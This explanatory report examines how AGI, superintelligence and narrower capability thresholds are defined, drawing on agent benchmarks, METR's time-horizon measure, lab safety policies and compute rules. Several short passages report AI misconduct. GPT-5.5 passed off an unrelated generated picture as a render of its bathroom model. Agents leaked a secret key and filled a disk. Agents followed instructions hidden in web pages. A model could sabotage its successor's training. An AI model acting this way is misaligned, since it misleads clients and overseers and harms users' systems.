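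Superintelligence needs some dimensions of agency more than others. A system can prove a famous theorem with very little efficacy, since its only output is text, and with as little autonomy as its developer likes. But it probably needs complex goals, because during a long proof it must set intermediate aims, notice when an approach has failed and try another. A developer can therefore withhold permission to act from a superintelligence much more easily than it can remove the system's ability to plan.

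Denying a model permission to act may only temporarily keep it from being an agent. Anthropic describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, which a programmer can build in a few lines of code. Anyone with unrestricted access to a superhuman question-answerer could ask it what to do next, have a program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. If a definition of superintelligence required agency, the same model would meet it only after somebody had written this loop.

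## Agents that use computers and tools

Nearly every commercial AI agent runs a loop in which a model chooses an action, and software carries it out and returns the result to the model.

### Booking a trip

In computer use, an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, so the model receives mostly screenshots. The loop has five steps:

1. A user gives the agent a goal. The software adds standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call.
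2. The software sends the model a screenshot or the output of its last tool call.
3. The model works out what has changed and chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain point, typing some text or calling a search tool.
4. The software performs the action, waits a few seconds and captures the result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model reports that it has finished, asks the user a question, or reaches a limit on steps or spending.

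Suppose a user in London asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for a meeting at 3 p.m. on Friday, returning on Sunday, for no more than £600.

| What the agent receives | What it does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Searches the user's email for the meeting's address | Noticing what the request leaves out |
| An airline's results page, half hidden by a cookie notice | Closes the notice and picks a £230 return flight | Reading an unfamiliar page |
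| A list of hotel prices from a tool call | Picks a room at £165 a night, for a total of £560 | Combining information from two sources |
| A checkout page that adds £48 for a cabin bag | Works out that the total is now £608 and looks for a cheaper room | Remembering the limit |
| A new email moving the meeting to 9 a.m. | Abandons the Friday flight and looks at Thursday | Revising a plan midway |
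| A £190 flight and three nights at £134, for a total of £640 with the bag | Asks whether to spend £40 more or travel without the bag | Knowing when to ask |

A conventional program could search for flights as long as the layout of the airline's website didn't change. The agent needs general ability to handle what a programmer could not script in advance, such as connecting an email about a meeting with a flight it has already chosen. Asking the final question also takes judgement, because an agent would be a nuisance if it overspent without asking or asked about every cookie notice.

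Agents can also call tools instead of clicking through a screen. If a hotel company offers an API, an interface through which one program can query another, a tool call returns exact prices with no risk of misreading the screen. But many programs have no API, while an agent can use the screen wherever a person could do the job. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a framework for long tasks, lets an agent use both the screen and typed system commands. In tests reported in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where models had the same choice, GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, files and APIs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and the screen. GPT-5.5's approach worked less well when an important condition appeared only on the screen.

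### What developers mean by "general"

Anthropic released computer use as a public test in October 2024, saying it was teaching Claude general computer skills instead of building a special tool for each task. OpenAI released Operator, which worked in a web browser, in January 2025. That July, it released ChatGPT agent, which had a whole virtual computer with a browser and a command line. Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025, mainly for browsers, and said it was not yet optimised for controlling a desktop computer.

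These products were general in different senses. An agent that can use any website can shop, fill in forms and look things up, but it cannot operate programs installed on the user's computer. An agent that can use any software can do both. An agent for any office task must also understand the work, because knowing how to use accounting software is not enough to prepare a set of accounts.

OpenAI's newer announcements use both of the last two meanings. Its *GPT-6 Astra* product page describes a model that works "across websites, desktop apps, and internal tools without APIs", which is generality across software. In a September 2026 post for businesses, OpenAI makes the broader claim that the model is "built for all the work businesses need to get done". The launch results OpenAI reported are more modest, with a score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

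| Product | Where it works | What "general" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | A desktop computer | Any software |
| Operator, January 2025 | A web browser | Any website |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A virtual computer | Any website, plus code and files |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, October 2025 | Mainly a web browser | Any website |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Websites, desktop programs, internal tools | Any software and, in the marketing, any office task |
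| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Computers, code and other agents | Long technical and office projects |

An agent may be able to use far more tools than it is allowed to. Businesses can restrict GPT-6 Astra to approved websites and programs and require approval for important actions. OpenAI also says the model should fill routine gaps from context, ask its user when the answer could change the outcome, and carry on with unaffected parts of the job while it waits. In the Lisbon example, it might look up trains from the airport while the user decides about the bag.

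OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Fortune that computer use could mark the start of the "AGI era", and that it was reasonable to call this model the first AGI. Computer use removes a major limit on which tasks a model can attempt, since so much paid work happens on a screen, but it doesn't show how well the model does that work.

### Which products count, and what their makers disclose

Staufer and colleagues chose 30 of 95 candidates for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Besides meeting the tests of agency described earlier, a product had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and able to do general-purpose tasks in practice, regardless of how it was marketed. They excluded GitHub Copilot under the last requirement because it was a coding-only tool. They kept Claude Code because a coding agent that can write and run any program can also sort a user's photographs or compile a sales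 report.

The 30 products are 12 chat applications, 5 agents that work mainly in a browser or on a device, and 13 business platforms on which companies build their own agents. On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale of autonomy, chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. One product can cover several levels. For example, ChatGPT might answer a question about hotels in one message and start booking a room in the next, and users may not expect the change.

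Developers disclosed much less about safety than about features. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty because the researchers found no public information. No internal safety results were available for 25 of the 30 products, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. The index's findings list only four products with a system card, a developer's report on testing and risks, written for the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Its case study of ChatGPT agent counts two.)

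A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute for a report on the agent itself. A model that gives safe answers in conversation may still follow instructions hidden in a web page once it has a browser and the user's passwords. Security researchers found weaknesses of this kind in Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025.

Websites often cannot tell when a visitor is an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 products tell users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Six products identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a site could check where they came from.

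The researchers used public documents and did not test the products, so an empty entry may mean that a company tested its agent and kept the results private. Only four companies sent substantive comments when asked to check their entries. However, the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety.

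According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the model caused unintended outcomes in 2.4 per cent of cases on an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 22 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test is internal, outsiders cannot tell how closely its tasks resemble what customers will ask for.

### OSWorld: from two-minute chores to long tasks

The main public test of computer use is OSWorld, which the research group XLANG Lab released in 2024. In each of its 369 tasks, an agent gets a working computer and an instruction, such as to change a setting or edit a spreadsheet. A program checks the computer's final state, so the agent can complete the task by any method that works.

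People completed 72.4 per cent of the tasks in the OSWorld test, while the best early agents completed about 12 per cent, according to Signal Census. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first Claude model with computer use, scored 14.9 per cent using screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. XLANG Lab later addressed more than 300 issues with the test, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed, and called the corrected version OSWorld-Verified.

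By August 2026 the top agent had reached 90.2 per cent on that version, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86 per cent without special access to code or to a program's internal structure (Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026)). Both scores are well above the human figure, but that figure comes from the uncorrected tasks. People would presumably score higher without the ambiguous instructions in those tasks.

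The tasks were also very short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* replaced them in June 2026 with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent submits an expenses claim. It reads a policy document, matches receipts in an email account to bank charges, finds the employee's details in an old report, and deals with an email that arrives while it is working. If the records conflict, it can question a simulated user, who knows only certain facts.

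Each task has about 27 checkpoints. A strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while a partial score gives the average share of checkpoints it passes. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard for the test, warns that companies have used different versions, subsets and graders, so the rows below show a trend more reliably than a ranking. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

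| System | Strict | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the test's makers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI, which helped make the test |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Tasks that work offline, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Tasks that work offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading |
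| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not listed | 89.3% | Later version (2.1), tasks that work offline |

The strict score is closer to what an employer needs, since an expenses claim with the wrong account code has to be sent back. A high partial score can come from a few mistakes in every task or many mistakes in some tasks. An agent with an independent 78 per cent chance of passing each checkpoint would almost never pass all 27 in one task. Fable 5.1 passed them all in over 40 per cent of tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated in the others. An employer would much prefer that pattern to one mistake in every task, provided somebody can identify the failed tasks.

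The first models to take the test could operate programs well, but they failed because they forgot conditions, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. Each spent less than 7 per cent of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Some also did damage. One agent published a project's code with a secret access key still in it, and another filled a nearly full disk with audio files.

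The cost per task has fallen as scores have risen. Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task, or roughly $350 for each task it finished completely. Simular, a company that also helped make the test, reports that its own agent costs $15.70 per task and has a strict score of 28 per cent, which works out to about $56 per finished task. These figures exclude the cost of finding and fixing failures. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, less than half the median time for a person.

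### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group, evaluates AI models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long the tasks take humans. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To estimate it, METR first needs human times. According to a review on emptysqua.re, METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success and a limit of eight hours. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people. The models then attempted the same tasks without a time limit, and METR fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

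p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where H is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. METR had last logged an update to the page in May, and much stronger models have appeared since.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
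|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

For Opus 4.6, H is 12 hours, and the 80 per cent figure implies that k is about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives the model about a 70 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task and a 40 per cent chance of completing a 24-hour one. The 80 per cent horizon, which is about a tenth as long as H, is more relevant for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

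The horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert, regardless of how long the model works on them. A model that finishes a 12-hour programming task in 20 minutes gets credit for 12 hours. Running longer doesn't increase the credit, so an agent that spends a week on a problem an expert would solve in an hour gets credit for one hour.

Time horizons have grown very fast. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025. A year later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, roughly 14 times longer, although METR had revised its tasks in between. The recent estimates are much less certain. In a February 2026 progress report, METR noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) acknowledged that even the revised set had few tasks that the latest models could not do. A 12-hour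 estimate therefore depends heavily on a handful of long tasks and the shape of the curve, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 60 hours.

METR drew its tasks from research and software engineering, and the results do not carry over to other work. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed at most 24 per cent of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none that take over 163 minutes. Opus 4.7 is the successor to the model with the 12-hour horizon, but its own 50 per cent horizon on this kind of office work would have been well under 45 minutes, if it had one at all. Anyone who cites a time horizon or calls a system "superhuman" therefore needs to specify which tasks the claim covers.

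### Paid and office work

In some kinds of work, the length of a task hardly predicts whether AI can do it. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

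The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Their capabilities were jagged within this single test, because they took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours but could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, tasks a professional can do quickly.

The best automation rate was 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in late 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent when allowed up to 24 hours and $150 for each project. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's work on most projects was still below the standard a client would pay for.

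Human judges have been essential. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to create an attractive picture that was not rendered from the model. A client would notice the mismatch on opening the file. An automated judge built for the index often did not inspect the work closely enough. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent.

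Freelance projects come with a written brief, but employees often have to work out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argued that even high scores on such benchmarks would not show that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather context for themselves, and the staff judged the results as they would a colleague's.

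*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the grading criteria. This does not mean that they could do 65 per cent of the jobs. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation, so its work is a narrow sample of office work, but its staff know exactly what they need, which outside graders rarely do.

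### When the agent is a team

For the Remote Labor Index results of July 2026, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent as a critic because it had found that agents accepted their own work too readily. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out.

An AI system's success rate can depend heavily on whether "the system" means one agent or two. Suppose a worker agent produces acceptable work in 40 per cent of attempts, and a critic agent approves all the acceptable work and a fifth of the rest. The critic then rejects 48 per cent of attempts, and after each rejection the worker may try again, up to three attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, the chance of delivering acceptable work is 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.48² × 0.4, or about 68 per cent. Both agents could be copies of the same model, which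 would then succeed 40 per cent of the time as a single copy and 68 per cent as a pair.

Commercial products now use much larger teams of agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature that lets a lead agent delegate research, debugging and building to other agents working in parallel. In November 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as its "strongest lead agent" and said it could coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, on engineering work lasting days.

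A user who sends one request to a team of AI agents and gets one answer has good reason to call the team a single agent, since it has one goal and the user may never see its members. But the members may use different models, work from different information, or undo one another's changes. If a developer switched half of them to a cheaper model, the system would be different even if its name stayed the same.

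*OSWorld 2.0* normally allows an agent 500 steps. If a lead agent could start 1,000 subagents with 500 steps each, the team could take half a million steps without any agent exceeding its limit. A fair comparison therefore has to limit the team's total steps or spending, as does a company that wants to cap what its agents can do overnight.

Scales of autonomy also become harder to apply. Feng and colleagues define each level by the user's role, but a subagent's immediate user is another agent. A subagent that asks its lead agent to approve every action looks closely supervised, at level 4 of 5, even if no person has checked the work all week. Judging how much control people have requires rating the whole team.

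A team of agents can also include people. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes workspaces in which several people set the strategy and Claude carries out the work. If such a team designs a good product, its success is weak evidence of what the agents could have done alone. A tester could find out by having the agents do similar projects without the people, at the same total cost.

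## Narrower definitions of advanced capability

No test covers everything a general-purpose agent might have to do at work, so companies and governments often use narrower definitions. These are based on one field, one kind of danger, the computing used in training, or AI's effect on the world.

### Superhuman at one thing

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Morris and colleagues place both systems in the narrow column of their grid, with AlphaGo at Level 4 (on a par with the top 1 per cent of skilled adults) and AlphaFold at Level 5 (better than all humans).

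AlphaGo's rating looks low, at least for its later versions. By 2017 one of them had won 60 online games in a row against strong professionals and beaten the world's top-ranked player 3–0.

AlphaFold's rating raises a different problem, because it is unclear whom the system outperforms. Biologists cannot work out how a chain of several hundred amino acids will fold just by reading the sequence, so they find out by experiment, such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which can take months or years. AlphaFold easily outperforms a person without a laboratory. It is also far faster and cheaper than laboratory experiments, but not always as accurate. A pocket calculator also outperforms everyone at mental arithmetic, and the grid puts it at Level 0 only because it is not AI. "Superhuman" is therefore most informative about tasks that skilled people already do well, such as playing Go.

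Even in Go, a system can be far better than people on average and still have a serious weakness. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program built on similar principles to AlphaGo. His strategy, which another program had discovered, was to slowly surround KataGo's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. KataGo would still count as superhuman under a definition based on average results, but not under one that required it to beat every human.

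### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

In June 2025, Microsoft applied the word "superintelligence" to a single field, medicine. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that the company's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors.

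The researchers turned 304 published cases into interactive exercises. The AI or the doctor began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. Each test had a price. A separate AI model held the full case record and revealed a finding only when asked for it. MAI-DxO used language models to play a panel of physicians, including one who suggested possible diseases and another who monitored costs.

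According to McKay, in *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 20 per cent for the doctors. In the underlying study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the most accurate setting, which produced this result, spent about $7,200 a case, while the doctors spent just under $3,000. A cheaper setting cost about a fifth less than the doctors and was still right 80 per cent of the time.

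The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the panel had 21 doctors from Britain and the United States. They were generalists, and they had to work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. Banning searches made sense because a doctor could have found the published answer online, but a general practitioner faced with a baffling case would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working from memory, but not that it beats a hospital.

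The choice of cases also favoured a system that can recall a very wide range of facts, because the journal publishes cases that are unusual. The Stack asked whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses", a reference to the advice medical students get to consider common illnesses first. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone who had a cold.

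Suppose a clinic sees 100,000 patients, of whom 100 have a rare disease. At the rates in the study, MAI-DxO would identify 85 of them and the doctors 20. Whether the clinic should use the system also depends heavily on how often it would wrongly suspect a rare disease in the other patients. The study had no way to estimate that rate, but if it were 1 per cent, about 1,000 people would have unnecessary tests.

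Microsoft called its result a path to medical superintelligence but did not define medical superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* later used more careful wording, saying that "in research settings" the system was more accurate than "the physician cohort we tested against". A fairer comparison would let specialists use their normal tools and would include common cases, rare cases and some healthy patients.

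### Thresholds for particular dangers

A capability threshold is a level of a specific ability at which a developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards. It can apply to a system that is far from AGI, and the ability need not be superhuman. A model that explains how to make a known poison may be dangerous even if it has less expertise than a good chemist, because far more people will use the model than talk to the chemist.

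Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets one threshold at AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. "Basic" means something like an undergraduate science degree. A higher threshold covers new weapons whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches this higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

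In the policy, "otherwise" refers to a fixed baseline, for example a world in which the team has access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model would look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and a series of small increases might never trigger the threshold. Genewein and colleagues restrict their human experts to the technology of 2010 for much the same reason.

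Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns sabotage by the AI itself. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Because it depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, testing the model alone cannot show whether it meets the threshold. The same model could meet it inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successor, but not in a travel agency.

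The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 covers similar ground and adds harmful manipulation, meaning AI that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. None of the three policies makes the arrival of AGI a trigger for safeguards.

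### AI that speeds up AI research

All three companies do have thresholds for AI that improves AI, and this is where their wording differs most.

| Policy | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical": a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | "Critical": a superhuman research scientist |
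| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI use makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Fully automates any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |

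Suppose a laboratory used to need 20 weeks to produce a new generation of models and now needs eight, because AI does much of the work. This 2.5-fold speed-up would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, though Google DeepMind does not put a number on "substantially". It would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, which would require a new generation every four weeks. All three laboratories could describe the situation accurately and still reach different conclusions about whether to add safeguards.

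Anthropic's doubling is a larger change than it may sound because progress compounds. In the policy's example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. Fitting two normal years into one therefore means a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. The new pace must also be double the fastest the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

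The policy distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose researchers on a ten-month project spend five months thinking and writing code and five months waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes them twice as fast at their own work, the project takes seven and a half months, so progress speeds up by only a third. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 after readers noticed that an earlier version could mean either kind of doubling.

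OpenAI's High level is closer to a measure of productivity. A company could reach it well before research itself moved twice as fast, so the level is more useful as an early warning. Applying it also requires judging how much a hypothetical assistant would be worth.

### How Anthropic crossed its own line

On November 5, 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how close the company was. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

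The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

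METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain it. But its baseline, the period before October 2025, is not quite the one in Anthropic's policy. If AI was already speeding up research then, the comparison understates how much faster the company is moving than it would without AI.

A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply to a measurement this uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards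 thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

On November 2, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in its report on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in another amended filing, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

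These statements are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole research programme. It is also sensible to count expected progress, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof will add its safeguards late. But outsiders cannot check an undisclosed forecast. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and Zinner notes that the company did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

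### Lines drawn by computing

Computing is much easier to measure. Before a training run begins, a developer can estimate how many arithmetic operations it will need, whereas tests of a finished model have to wait until after training. A threshold based on this estimate gives the developer and the regulator time to prepare.

California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting one large training run into stages. The law covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so it would not cover a weather model trained with 10^27 operations.

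The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition resembles the generality column of the Morris grid with a low standard of performance. Because "significant" is vague, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines added a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

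The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models have further duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. A developer may argue that its model does not pose this risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may apply the same duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

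Falling computing costs weaken these thresholds because many more companies can afford to cross them, and the models that do may be unremarkable by the standards of the time. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million hours of chip time on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $35 million four years later.

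Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, the rate in Anthropic's example. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both the Californian and European thresholds. The law would then no longer presume the model dangerous, even though it would be as dangerous as the one trained today.

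Legislators cannot fix both problems by changing the training compute threshold. Raising it exempts more of the unremarkable models but also more of the efficient and dangerous ones, while lowering it does the reverse. Training compute also doesn't account for capability gains after training. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies as a team, and neither increases its training compute.

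### A secret line for cyberattacks

The US government took a different approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order uses the term "covered frontier model" but gives no computing figure. It directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide, after consulting other officials, which models qualify. The definition is therefore a threshold for dangerous cyber capability, although the term suggests a class of large general models.

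Developers of covered models may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a licensing requirement.

Testing for the dangerous ability avoids the problem of falling costs, since a small model that can hack a bank is as much of a concern as a large one. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to do well or badly on them. But secrecy also means that a company has to ask whether its model qualifies, and outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. The definition would also exclude a model that was brilliant at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline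 to take part.

### Transformative AI

The remaining kind of definition is based on a system's effects on the world rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term became popular among people who study the long-term effects of AI. Morris and colleagues quote a 2023 mission statement in which Anthropic hoped to "ensure transformative AI helps people and society".

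The definition avoids most of the arguments about AGI because it doesn't require a comparison group, a list of tasks or a general system. A set of narrow programs might qualify if it made energy almost free, but a general intelligence that nobody was allowed to use would not. For someone deciding how much to prepare for AI, the size of the change may matter more than the kind of machine that causes it.

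To make "transformative AI" measurable, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed in 2020 defining it as AI that would raise the growth of the world economy roughly tenfold, to 20 or 30 per cent a year. An economy growing at 25 per cent a year doubles in about three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

Economic growth is a poor warning sign, though. Economic historians estimate that income per person in Britain grew by well under 1 per cent a year until about 1830, so someone watching the growth figures in 1800 could easily have missed the industrial revolution. Growth is also a poor way to classify disasters, since an engineered pandemic could change history as much as the steam engine did while shrinking the economy.

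An AI system's effects also depend on much besides the system itself, which is why Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do. If one country bans AI doctors and another welcomes them, the same model could be transformative only in the second. Regulators also need to act before the transformation, but a definition based on effects applies only once it is under way.

Before joining Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman proposed a smaller test of an AI's effects. In his "Modern Turing Test", an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Success would be a sign of what he calls artificial capable intelligence. Morris and colleagues like the test's emphasis on a long, realistic task but worry about rewarding a system for profit alone. A system could also pass by luck. If 1,000 useless systems each staked the whole sum on a fair bet that paid ten times the stake, about 100 would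 pass. A tester would have to repeat the trial many times or examine how each system made its money.

### Are narrow definitions enough for policy?

People who write safety rules have good reason to prefer narrow definitions. A company can use a threshold for biological weapons to decide which experts to hire, which tests to run and which requests to block, but it could not decide these things just from knowing that a model is an AGI. Policymakers can also agree that nobody should sell an automated weapons adviser even if they disagree completely about the nature of intelligence, and they can act years before anyone settles that argument.

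The claim that narrow thresholds are easy to test has become weaker. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out an earlier research threshold, for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) criticised the company's report of that month for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Narrow thresholds remain easier to test than AGI, but deciding whether a model has crossed the most important one now depends largely on judgement.

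The more serious reply is that some dangers come from generality itself. A general system can do things that nobody thought to include in a list of thresholds. It can also combine abilities that are harmless separately. For example, a model slightly below the threshold for cyberattacks might persuade an employee to reveal a password, then use it to get past defences that the model could not have broken. Separate tests of hacking and persuasion could both miss this. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system acquires skills matters, since expert knowledge of chemical engineering is more worrying in a system that reasons poorly about ethics.

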